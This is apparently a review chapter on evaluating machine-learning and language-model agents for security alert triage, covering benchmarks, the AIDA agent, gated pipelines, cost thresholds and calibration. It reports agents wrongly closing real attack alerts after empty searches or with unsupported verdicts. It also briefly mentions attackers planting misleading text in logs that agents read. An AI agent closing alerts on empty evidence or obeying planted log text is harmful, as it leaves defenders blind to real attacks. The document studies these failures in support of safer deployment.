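The main part of Ghifiardi and Rachman's study looks at first like the test everyone wants. It uses 74,909 real alerts from the telecommunications company, each with an analyst's verdict. The models trained on 559,792 events from a 270-day period and faced alerts from the following 90 days. Ghifiardi and Rachman compared three methods:

- A reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards which alerts to escalate.
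- An isolation forest, which flags alerts that are easy to separate from the rest.
- An autoencoder, which learns to reproduce harmless alerts and flags those it reproduces badly.

All three methods met the study's main limit, that no more than 10% of escalated alerts should be harmless. Harmless alerts made up 0% of those escalated by reinforcement learning, 0.7% by the autoencoder and 4.1% by the isolation forest.

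The SIEM had already assigned every alert to a category, and a trivial baseline using only that field, converted to a number, had an AUC of 0.995 against the analysts' verdicts. The isolation forest and the autoencoder had this field among their seven inputs but reached only about 0.71, and without it they did worse than guessing. Ghifiardi and Rachman also trained a simple supervised model on the same seven inputs, as an upper limit, and it reached 0.798. This is hard to explain, because the model could have scored about 0.995 by using the category alone.

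The category could agree so well with the verdicts for several reasons. It may be very good. Analysts may see the category and follow it, in which case their verdicts aren't an independent check. Or the SIEM's maker may have used past verdicts to revise the categories. Ghifiardi and Rachman confirmed that their own code converts the category by a fixed rule, and they recommend checking whether past verdicts shaped the categories before anyone deploys such a system. Until then, the test may partly measure how well software can predict analysts' habits.

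The 74,909 alerts also contain only 503 different combinations of the seven inputs, so many are effectively repeats. Half of the alerts were threats, whereas about 0.01% of the network alerts at the supercomputing centre came from successful attacks. At the isolation forest's main setting, 95.9% of the alerts it selected were threats. With the same error rates and one threat in every 100 alerts, that share would fall to about 19%.

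### Report recall within the alert budget

A limit on the share of harmless alerts, like the one in this study, doesn't measure how many attacks a system misses. The reinforcement learning system made no false escalations in its 298 highest-ranked groups, which hold about 11,000 alerts. But the test period contained 37,205 threats, so those groups captured at most 30% of them. The result also depends on ranking groups of identical alerts. When the same system ranked alerts individually, only 49.7% of its top 10,487 were threats, no better than chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman prefer the group ranking because tied scores distort the individual one. But analysts work on individual alerts, and a gap this large needs a better explanation.

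The opposite error is to report recall without a limit on false alarms. In Canale's simulated company, a set of fixed rules for known attacks found 73% of attacks, more than several of the learned systems, but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to ten false positives a day, the rules found no attacks, and when limited to 100, they found 1%. The best system found 71% with the limit of ten.

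The false-positive budget also has to match the size of the organisation. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one system's recall within ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack was ranked against ten times as much ordinary activity. A small pilot will therefore overstate how well a detector performs across the whole company, unless the number of analysts grows as well.

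The same kinds of system did far worse on real data than in the simulation. Canale tested them on 58 days of sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a hired team had staged attacks. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the systems raised only one correct alert. Neither result is typical, because the laboratory data come from one kind of log, while the simulated company records everything and links every account to its devices. Canale describes the simulation's positive results as best cases.

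### Run silently on live data

In the last step, often called shadow mode, the detector scores live activity but closes no alerts, and the analysts doing triage don't see its output. This catches differences between prepared test data and a working system. In Canale's simulation, removing the list of company devices increased one system's false positives by 64%, because it could no longer link a laptop and an account to the same person. Late and missing events cut its recall from 62% to 58%. Tests on saved data usually miss such problems, because the late events have arrived by the time anyone runs them.

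Hiding the output also keeps the analysts' verdicts independent of it, but those verdicts still need checking. Ghifiardi and Rachman had four analysts review sets of alerts without knowing how the researchers had chosen them, and on the comparison set the analysts agreed no more often than expected by chance. It is therefore worth having two people separately grade the same sample of the detector's alarms.

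Running the detector silently for a few weeks will show fairly well how many alarms it raises and how many are false, but very little about its recall. The commercial SOC described earlier reported only about three incidents a month across two customers. If a detector caught all three incidents in a month, its true recall could still be as low as 29%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

Replaying attacks during the silent run gives a usable count of hits and misses, but only for attacks that are already known. Teuwen and colleagues fed recorded attack traffic through the SOC's tools, changing the addresses to fit the monitored network, so that the attacks raised the same alerts as real ones would have. They then inspected all 616 alerts to make sure that none were caused by how they had inserted the traffic. Without that check, a detector might learn to spot the replay.

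### How little evidence comes from working SOCs

Few published systems have been through anything like this. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening from 2015 to 2026 and graded each by where its evidence came from:

- Tier 1a is a peer-reviewed trial of a system in real use, with analysts involved.
- Tier 1b is evidence from real use that comes from a vendor or a preprint.
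- Tier 2 is a test on public data or in a detailed simulation.
- Tier 3 is a test on limited or artificial data, or no measurement at all.

A separate mark identifies studies that measure a real SOC without changing anything, such as Yang and colleagues' count of true attacks. The grades describe how close the evidence is to real use, so a Tier 2 study can be better science than a Tier 1 study.

Only a small share of the 87 studies reach Tier 1. The survey's comparison tables cover 29 core studies that its authors chose as representative, and their grades break down like this:

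| Task | Tier 1a | Tier 1b | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering alerts | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking alerts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Linking alerts into incidents | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Language-model assistance | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Filtering has the best evidence, although the numbers are small. Research on linking alerts has the most impressive scores, with several systems above 0.95 on their chosen measure. However, none of the 11 studies took place in a working SOC, and nine rely mainly on the same family of data from a US military research programme. The two Tier 1b studies of language models measured how analysts used an assistant and how fast and accurately novices worked with one. Neither tested a model that closes alerts without a person.

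Even the Tier 1a studies leave large gaps. One reports 99.6% recall for highly critical alerts, but at a single organisation and with inputs that nobody else can obtain. Another reports a 53% cut in false positives but didn't follow the system over time. DeepCASE, also in this tier, reduced analysts' workload by about 90% on data in which roughly one alert in 230 belonged to an attack. Teuwen and colleagues used data in which the ratio was one in 40,000 and found that this kind of imbalance had by far the largest influence on how well the tool worked.

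The grades involve some judgement. One group of authors assigned them without a second, independent rating. Some of the Tier 1a studies are by the survey's own authors, though colleagues with no part in those papers graded them. The survey also required most preprints to have at least ten citations, which excludes much of the newest work. These choices could move a few studies between columns but wouldn't fill the empty ones.

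The shortage exists partly because there are hardly any suitable data. Ndichu and colleagues inventoried 22 public data sets and found none that fully supports a test of alert ranking. Such a test would need analysts' verdicts, a record of how they investigated and enough history to follow changes over time. For now, a SOC that wants this kind of evidence has to collect it from its own alerts.

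## Testing language-model agents that investigate alerts

In 2026, several research groups tested language-model agents that decide on their own whether to close an alert, but only on replayed or simulated attacks. These tests have to examine the evidence behind the verdict as well as the verdict itself, because a triage agent chooses which evidence to use.

### How an agent investigates

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent they built while working in a large university's SOC. An alert there often concerns traffic between the university's network and a suspicious outside address. The agent gathers the evidence in a series of lookups:

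1. It checks the outside address against threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious addresses.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that communicated with that address around the time of the alert.
3. It looks up which device was using that machine's network address at that moment.
4. It finds the device's owner in a register.

The third and fourth lookups each need a value from the one before, so nobody can write all the queries in advance. Instead, the model works out what it needs next, calls a tool to get it, and repeats this until it can draft a report. An analyst then decides what to do with the alert. The model's tools can read data but can't change anything, so a failed run wastes only time.

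Some commercial agents can act before an analyst decides. *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes AlertZero, a set of agents that the security company Elastic released as a preview in November 2026. The agents propose actions, such as closing a false positive, and attach supporting evidence. An analyst must approve each action in the strictest mode, but in the loosest, analysts review the results of selected actions only afterwards, so a mistake takes effect before anyone has checked it.

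An agent's choice of searches can determine its verdict. Suppose that a thief, not the employee, made the hotel sign-in in the earlier example, then switched to another network and downloaded the finance department's files. An agent that searched only for other activity from the hotel's address would find nothing and miss the thief, even if it reasoned sensibly about that result. Searching for activity on the employee's account would reveal the downloads.

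The opposite problem is a correct verdict with no investigation behind it, which is easy to reach when most alerts are harmless.

### Correct answers without searching

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a public competition from 2017 in which players answer questions about two attacks on a fictional company by searching its logs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with tools, earning 93.9% of the points. Given only the questions and no tools, it still earned 50.0%, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%.

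The most likely explanation is that the answers were in these models' training data, although some may simply be easy to guess. The effect varied a lot. Claude Fable 5 scored 14.6% without tools and 88.4% with them, so searching accounted for much more of its score. Anyone testing an agent on public data should run it once without tools to see how much of the score remains.

Counting tool calls cannot replace that check. Claude Opus 4.8 made 603 calls in the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and earned only 73.0% of the points. Kassianik and colleagues found that agents often made the extra calls after they had already missed the important field.

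Performance can also fall sharply when nobody tells the model what to look for. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to mark the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. It is slightly older than the models in the competition test, but the difference in task probably explains more of the gap. The competition questions narrowed the search, and most came with the answers to earlier questions.

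Triage lies somewhere between these two tasks, since an alert gives the agent a starting point but no list of questions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) resembles triage in that agents answer questions by searching 57 tables of security logs, but they don't have to decide whether to close an alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes alert triage and concludes that models still need better reasoning and reliability. However, it gives the agent a recording of the relevant network traffic, which makes it much easier to know where to look.

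### ALERT-BENCH

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of the whole task of investigating an alert. The benchmark uses a working SIEM to replay logs from a simulated company network that came under a staged attack over four days. The agent starts with a single alert. It can search for related alerts by rule, machine and time, search for events involving a particular address or user, count alerts, look for unusual patterns and identify machines. It must then close or escalate the alert and give its reasons. The correct labels come from a record of the attacker's actions that the agent never sees.

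The test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on every alert, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The paper gives some results as rates, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts closed, out of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, out of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls and answers in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
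| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Even the best method wrongly closed two in every five attack alerts. ReAct, the method the university's agent uses, closed more than half. Extra computation didn't help either, as Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and did worst.

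Most of these alerts could be judged correctly, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five methods. The methods all used the same model and tools, so many of the misses came from how each one organised the work. GPT-4.1 was 18 months old when the paper appeared in October 2026, and a newer model might miss fewer alerts. The paper's records of each investigation are more useful than its miss rates, because they show where to look for mistakes in any agent.

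### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues traced many of the wrong closures to searches that returned no records. An empty result shows only that nothing matched the query, which may have had the wrong address or too short a time window. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign of safety. When none of ReAct's searches returned records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

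Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 937 of those alerts were harmless. In a real queue, where attacks are much rarer, almost all such closures would be correct, so a SOC could easily overlook that the agents had found no records.

Empty searches can't explain all the wrong closures. In 391 of the 602 cases where the five methods wrongly closed an attack alert, at least one search had returned records. The comparison also shows only a correlation, and alerts with few related records may be harder to judge anyway.

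Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. With Self-Refine, the agent mostly erred by escalating harmless alerts it had correctly closed, whereas Chain-of-Verification's review reduced the number of attack alerts it escalated from 121 to 67.

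One reason may be that the review seldom added facts. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted those it already had. A vendor's assurance that an agent double-checks its conclusions is therefore worth little without a count of how many wrong verdicts the check corrects and how many correct ones it makes wrong.

The agents also did not search more before closing an alert than before escalating one. Closing should require more evidence, because analysts may never look at the alert again. Yet the number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods made fewer searches that returned records before closing. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 such searches before closing and 2.55 before escalating. Part of that gap may come from the alerts themselves, because a scan leaves many records to find.

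### AIDA, a design that demands more before closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct these faults. It divides the work among four components. Three are roles given to a language model, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software.

- **Strategist:** plans the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the evidence for it.
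- **Executor:** runs each search and records whether it returned records, returned nothing or failed.
- **Adversary:** checks the proposed verdict against the evidence, without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and points out contradictions or gaps.
- **Judge:** weighs the proposal and the challenge, then gives the final verdict or orders another round of searching.

An investigation can have up to three rounds, each with up to five searches. The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can close one only if evidence positively explains the activity as harmless or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing, not just because a search found nothing.

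One alert in the test concerned a user who had signed in to a mail server. The Strategist found seven successful logins in three minutes from one internal address and proposed, with 95% confidence, escalating the alert because the pattern looked like a script. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

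On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, barely more than the 18.0% that came from the attack. The agents' behaviour also changed, with AIDA making an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

Each alert took AIDA about 13 seconds and cost $0.109, compared with $0.016 for the cheapest of the five simpler methods. The SOC in the earlier example, with 50,000 alerts a day, would pay about $5,450 a day. AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At that rate, the SOC's analysts would receive nearly 600 harmless alerts a day along with about five real ones.

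### Checking the AIDA result

Missed attack alerts fell sharply, from 40.4% to 3.1%, but the test has a serious weakness. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all others would have 97.8% recall and no false positives, beating AIDA on both measures without investigating anything.

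That program is not a fair competitor, because choosing its rules requires knowing the labels. It would also do badly on a network where broken links and search-engine crawlers cause the same errors. But it means that an agent could get a high score on this test by being rightly suspicious of web errors, without investigating.

The results by type of attack add to the doubt. AIDA escalated 217 of the 220 alerts from two kinds of web scan, but mostly missed the alerts that a simple rule could not have picked out. It escalated only one of these five, which came from the rest of the attack and involved probing for network services and gaining administrator rights. However, five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, and three of them had log lines identical to harmless ones.

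AIDA was also designed with knowledge of the test. Tsegai and colleagues studied how the five methods failed on these 1,247 alerts, built AIDA to avoid those failures and then ran it on the same alerts. They adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts, but those came from the same four-day scenario. They told AIDA that, for scans, an alert's content may be the only sign of an attack. This is sensible advice in general, but it also fits nearly every attack alert in the test.

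The debate between the roles seems to matter less than the design suggests. All 31 times the Judge overruled the Strategist, it correctly closed a false alarm. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had wanted to close. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist caught 50 without the Adversary or the Judge, the same number as the full system. The full system escalated one harmless alert instead of five, but used more than five times as much text. Most of the gain in recall therefore probably comes from the Strategist's instructions and the way the Executor presents the evidence. A team could copy both and use less text than the full system does.

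A second scenario provides better evidence because it involved different attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and the researchers left the instructions unchanged. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, a standard 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The paper reports no results for the five simpler methods on this scenario, so it is unclear how hard the alerts were to classify.

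AIDA missed only one attack there, after a poorly chosen search. An attacker was requesting long lists of web addresses to find hidden pages, and one request raised an alert. The Strategist searched for the exact path in that request. The path occurred only once in the sweep, so the search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed to close the alert. A search for other requests by the same visitor would probably have revealed the sweep. The Adversary can point out gaps, but here it had the same poor evidence as the other roles.

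The result also depends on the model. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a SOC can run on its own hardware, AIDA matched its GPT-4.1 score on 300 alerts. With Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size, AIDA caught only 9% of the attack alerts. A team that changes the model inside an agent should test the agent as if it were new.

### What a triage model removes from the queue

Canale tested newer models on a wider range of attacks, using the simulated company described in the previous section. In this setup, detectors combine weak signals about a person, account or machine into an alert with a risk score. The model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background information such as who owns the device. It closes alerts that it judges benign with at least 70% confidence.

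Canale counts attacks rather than alerts, and it treats an attack as lost only when the model closes every alert about it. The simulation contained 73 attacks, and the detectors had found 39 of them before triage began.

| Triage | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

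Without search tools, both models removed about 90% of the false positives, raising the share of real alerts among those shown to analysts from 57% to 88%. Analysts would see this improvement but would have no way of noticing that the models had also removed up to 17 attacks.

Search tools let Gemini 4 keep three more attacks but nearly tripled the false positives that remained. The test was a single two-day simulation, so the three-attack difference could easily be chance.

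Every event the models cited was in the material they had received, and for real attacks, more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. The models had found relevant evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer who only checked that the cited events existed would have approved these closures. Attackers can also plant misleading text in the logs an agent reads, so its test cases should include some manipulated records.

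### A fixed policy around the model

Canale concludes that a model should not filter alerts on its own, and built a pipeline in which fixed rules limit what it may close. Rare and severe signals go directly to analysts, and so does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model assesses only the remaining alerts, and any that it does not label benign with at least 90% confidence also go to a person.

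Canale ran this pipeline with Gemini 4 on three simulations, and then on three fresh ones generated after the design was final:

| | First three simulations | Three fresh simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected before triage | 127 | 128 |
| Sent to analysts whatever the model's verdict | 102 | 105 |
| Dependent on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Lost because of the model | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day after triage | 5.8 | 5.8 |

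In the first three simulations, the model cut false positives from 17.8 a day to 5.8 and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on it. On fresh data it missed 4 of 23. Canale accepts that the perfect score was due to the first simulations rather than the pipeline. The score was not strong evidence of safety, because a model that misses one attack in eight would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 25. Across all six simulations, the model missed 4 of the 48 attacks that depended on it, and 4 of the 255 that the detectors had found.

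The second figure is low mainly because the policy sent about four-fifths of the attacks to people regardless of the model. That makes the policy easier to trust than the model, since anyone can check that a fixed rule sends high-risk alerts to a person.

Canale's own comparisons suggest that the limits on the model explain only part of the good results. Without these limits, the system would have missed four more attacks in the first three simulations, and analysts would have received 2.5 fewer false positives a day. Better detectors made a much larger difference. In one simulation, analysts received 37% of all attacks when the model worked behind a simple detection stage and 67% when the same model worked behind the improved one, with the same number of false positives.

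The pipeline also has more chances to catch an attack that raises several alerts. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts containing evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. If an attack raises only one alert and the model closes it, no other alert is left for an analyst to investigate. Even when one of several alerts stays open, an analyst has to recognise what it means without the others.

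Limits based on the model's own confidence can fail completely. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model trained on past alerts, the new model reported 90% confidence in every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped it from closing an alert. The model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. The risk score still worked because it came from the detectors.

The pipeline also inherits its detectors' weakness on attack types held out from tuning. In the first three simulations, only 14 of 81 such attacks (17%) reached analysts, compared with 113 of 128 (88%) for the types used in tuning. The model lost none of the attacks in these simulations, so the whole difference arose before triage, and testing only the triage agent would have missed the pipeline's biggest problem.

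These are best-case figures, like Canale's other simulation results. The simulations also contain about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real SOC would face. Gemini 4 can give different answers to the same alert even on its most repeatable setting, so each test needs more than one run.

### Scoring the investigation itself

An agent can reach the right verdict for poor reasons, so *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the quality of its investigation too. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, used 129 patterns from past incidents to stage 794 cases in real cloud accounts. Of these, 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless activity that looks suspicious. Security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should find.

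The benchmark gives an agent three scores:

- **Verdict:** how many attacks it recognises and how many harmless cases it dismisses.
- **Depth:** how many of the expected new findings it reports. A finding counts as new only if it was not in the alert, adds independent evidence and required a search.
- **Tool use:** how many of the expected tools it used.

An agent investigating an alert about the use of stolen credentials gets no credit for depth if it only rewords the alert. It gets credit for each fact it discovers, such as which files the thief copied and where those files went. A program compares the agent's report with the engineers' list by measuring how much of the wording overlaps in the same order, and its matches agreed with human judgements 91.3% of the time. Overlap in wording is an imperfect measure because a report could name the wrong file in a sentence that otherwise matches.

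Begimher and colleagues tested their own agent, which recognised 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of harmless cases. They compare these rates with 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced analysts, but the analysts' figures come from general SOC records rather than from the same cases. The agent reported an average of 5.67 new findings per case.

The overall depth figures contain an error. The paper reports that 68.4% of attack cases had at least five new findings but only 64.6% had at least three, which is impossible. The results for each type of attack look more consistent. Weighted by the number of cases, they imply that about 45% of attack cases had five or more new findings, and that the agent found about a third of the expected new facts.

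The results by type also show why depth is worth measuring. The agent recognised 96.3% of attacks that ran malicious files but found only 18.0% of the expected new facts. It had access to a log of actions in the cloud account, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine. It also dismissed fewer than half of the harmless cases of this type, so its high detection rate may come more from a readiness to call such cases attacks than from anything it discovered. The agent used every expected tool in every investigation, so its tool-use score of 100% didn't reveal these problems.

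A SOC could apply the same method to its own replayed attacks by writing down, before running the agent, what an investigator should find. Begimher and colleagues report depth mainly for attacks, but it matters just as much for harmless cases if an agent will close alerts. For the hotel sign-in, the expected findings might be a travel booking, a company laptop and no unusual activity afterwards. An agent that closed the alert without finding any of these would reach the right verdict without evidence to support it.

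## Deciding which alerts the machine may close

A test gives a rough idea of how often a system is wrong. Whether the system should close alerts on its own also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack, c_F the cost of checking a harmless alert, and c_M the cost of closing a real attack. If the machine closes the alert, the expected cost is p × c_M, because closing does harm only when the alert is real. If a person checks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_F, because the time is wasted only when the alert is harmless. (Someone has to investigate a real attack anyway, so that time doesn't count.) Checking is cheaper when p × c_M is greater than (1 − p) × c_F. Solving for p gives the rule:

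escalate when p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a missed attack and a wasted check are equally bad, the machine may close an alert when the probability of an attack is below 50%. If a missed attack is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%.

That last figure is also the base rate in the earlier example of a SOC with 50,000 alerts a day, five of them from attacks. An alert is therefore already at the threshold before the model provides any evidence about it, and a person should look at it unless the model provides good evidence that it is safer than average.

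c_M is the hardest number to estimate. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM report that puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.88 million. If c_M is that full amount and a ten-minute check costs $10, the ratio is 488,000 to 1 and the threshold is 0.0002%. A better estimate of c_M is the damage multiplied by the chance that nobody catches the attack later, because the attack may fail or raise more alerts after one is wrongly closed. That chance is highest for the last alert an intruder sets off, and nobody knows at the time which alert is the last.

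Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried the rule on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network records used to test attack detectors. They counted a missed attack as ten false alarms. One of their two models, a random forest, gave these results:

| Threshold for escalating | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
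| 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| 9%, with corrected probabilities | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The last row changes both the threshold and the probabilities. When Chowdhury and Tanvir plotted cost against the threshold using only corrected probabilities, cost rose quickly as the threshold went up, so the threshold probably accounts for most of the gain.

A program applied the 70% threshold in this test, with no analysts involved, although Chowdhury and Tanvir present it as the behaviour of people who rely too much on a displayed score. Their conclusion that the threshold substantially increases missed attacks holds for their other model, where misses rose from 23,693 to 32,490, but the random forest missed only 109 more attacks and its total cost fell slightly.

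### Setting the threshold from capacity

In practice, a SOC can rarely afford the threshold that the cost rule gives. Suppose a fairly good model ranks the 50,000 alerts in the example, and each check takes ten minutes:

| Alerts in order of score | Average probability of attack | Expected attack alerts | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 4% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Next 150 | 1% | 1.5 | 25 |
| Next 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 133 |
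| Next 4,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 667 |
| Last 45,000 | 0.0007% | 0.3 | 7,500 |

At a cost ratio of 10,000 to 1, people should check roughly the first 5,000 alerts, which would take 104 eight-hour shifts a day. A team of four who did nothing else could check about 200 a day. In practice, the team's available time therefore sets the threshold, which here is somewhere between 1% and 0.1%.

Under the cost rule, that threshold implies a cost for a missed attack. A team that stops at probability p is acting as if a missed attack costs (1 − p)/p times as much as a wasted check. Leaving the 0.1% alerts unread makes sense only if a missed attack costs less than 999 times as much as a wasted check, or about $10,000 at $10 a check.

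A manager who thinks the true figure is $100,000 can see what the small team is costing. Each day, checking the next 800 alerts would cost $8,000 and avoid an expected $80,000 in losses. Checking the 4,000 after that would cost about $40,000 and avoid about $40,000, so there would be little reason to hire analysts for those. These amounts are invented, but a SOC can do the same calculation with its own figures and replace a vague complaint about staffing with a specific proposal that someone can approve or reject.

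The threshold should also change with the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that can pass cases to experts with limited time, and treats the cost of passing on a case as dependent on how busy the experts are. Checking an alert always takes an analyst's time, but during a major incident it also delays every alert behind it, which raises c_F and therefore the threshold. A SOC should set a maximum threshold in advance, because an intruder can fill the queue on purpose.

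### Checking that 1% means 1%

The cost rule works only if the model's scores are calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the alerts it scores at 1% turn out to be attacks, and likewise for other scores. Many models rank alerts well but are badly calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If it gave every alert in the example a score of 0.01%, the overall share of attacks, it would not help separate attacks from harmless alerts.

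To check calibration, a team groups past alerts by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were attacks. A reliability diagram plots the two, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If the model scored 20,000 alerts at about 1% but only 50 were attacks, the true probability for that group was 0.25%.

Two standard methods correct the scores without retraining the model, and Chowdhury and Tanvir used one for each of their models. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more data. Either way, the team should fit the correction on alerts that the model did not train on.

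Calibration done on one mix of alerts is wrong for another. Suppose a team calibrates a model on data in which half the alerts are attacks, and the model scores a new alert at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. In a queue where one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the team has to divide those odds by 9,999, which leaves a probability of about 1%. Even this adjustment assumes that attacks and harmless alerts look the same in the calibration data and the queue. Scores from public data sets, where attacks are common, therefore can't be used directly in the cost rule.

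Calibration is hardest to check for the lowest-scoring alerts, which are the main candidates for closing. In the table above, the 1% group should produce about 45 attack alerts a month, enough to reveal a serious error. The bottom group should produce only nine among 1.35 million alerts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of the alerts in a group are attacks, a team would have to review about 30,000 randomly chosen alerts from it and find no attacks. At ten minutes per alert, the review would take 5,000 hours.

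A model can be well calibrated on last year's alerts and still give a new attack technique a score of almost zero, because calibration describes an average over past cases. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if scores are too high for email alerts and too low for cloud alerts. A team should check calibration separately for each major alert type and not treat a very low score on an unfamiliar kind of alert as evidence that the alert is harmless.

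### When the machine should ask a person

The simplest form of deferral uses two confidence thresholds. The machine closes alerts below the lower threshold, acts on those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person.

The range of probabilities treated as doubtful has to surround the threshold set by the cost rule. If that threshold is 0.01%, the doubtful alerts are those with probabilities near 0.01%. Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, because the model is least sure there. But their cost rule already escalated everything above 9%, so the safety rule never changed a decision.

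A confidence band also doesn't account for whether an analyst would do better than the model. Suppose an analyst has time for one more alert. On the first candidate, the model and the analyst each have a 55% chance of being right, because the logs needed to decide are missing. On the second, the model has a 70% chance and the analyst 95%, because she knows the site. A confidence rule sends her the first alert, even though her review would improve accuracy only on the second.

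Learning to defer tries to fix this by training a model to predict when a person will be right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe a version with three parts:

- A classifier estimates the probability that a case is positive (in their test, fraudulent).
- A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly.
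- An optimiser assigns all the cases at once, keeping the expected cost of errors as low as possible without exceeding anyone's workload limit.

Earlier methods often trained the classifier and the deferral model together and did not penalise the classifier for mistakes on cases that would go to analysts. Alves and colleagues point out that such a classifier performs worst on the cases it must decide alone when analysts are away. They train the parts separately and set the workload limits only when assigning cases, so a change in the rota doesn't require retraining.

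In tests on financial fraud alerts, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The tests used nine synthetic analysts because few large data sets record several people's decisions. The method would be harder still to apply in a SOC, because the second model learns from cases where both the analyst's answer and the correct answer are on record. In a SOC, the analyst's verdict is usually recorded as the correct answer, so a model trained on those records would learn to predict that analysts are never wrong.

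### Learning to defer from feedback

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built a system for SOCs that keeps adjusting what it defers. It works in four steps:

1. Four classifiers together grade each alert as normal, low, medium, high or critical.
2. If the alert matches one that an analyst has already graded, the system reuses the analyst's grade.
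3. For every other alert it reaches, a reinforcement learning agent either accepts the classifiers' grade or defers to the analyst.
4. The analyst's answer becomes a reward. The agent gains 9 points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers misgraded, and less for lower grades. It loses 5 for deferring an alert they had right, and gets 0 if it doesn't defer.

Under these rewards, taking one alert at a time, deferring a critical alert is worthwhile only if the chance that the classifiers misgraded it exceeds 5 in 14, or 36%. That threshold is very high for an alert that may be critical. Jalalvand and colleagues note that a SOC can change the reward values, and it should do so before using such a system.

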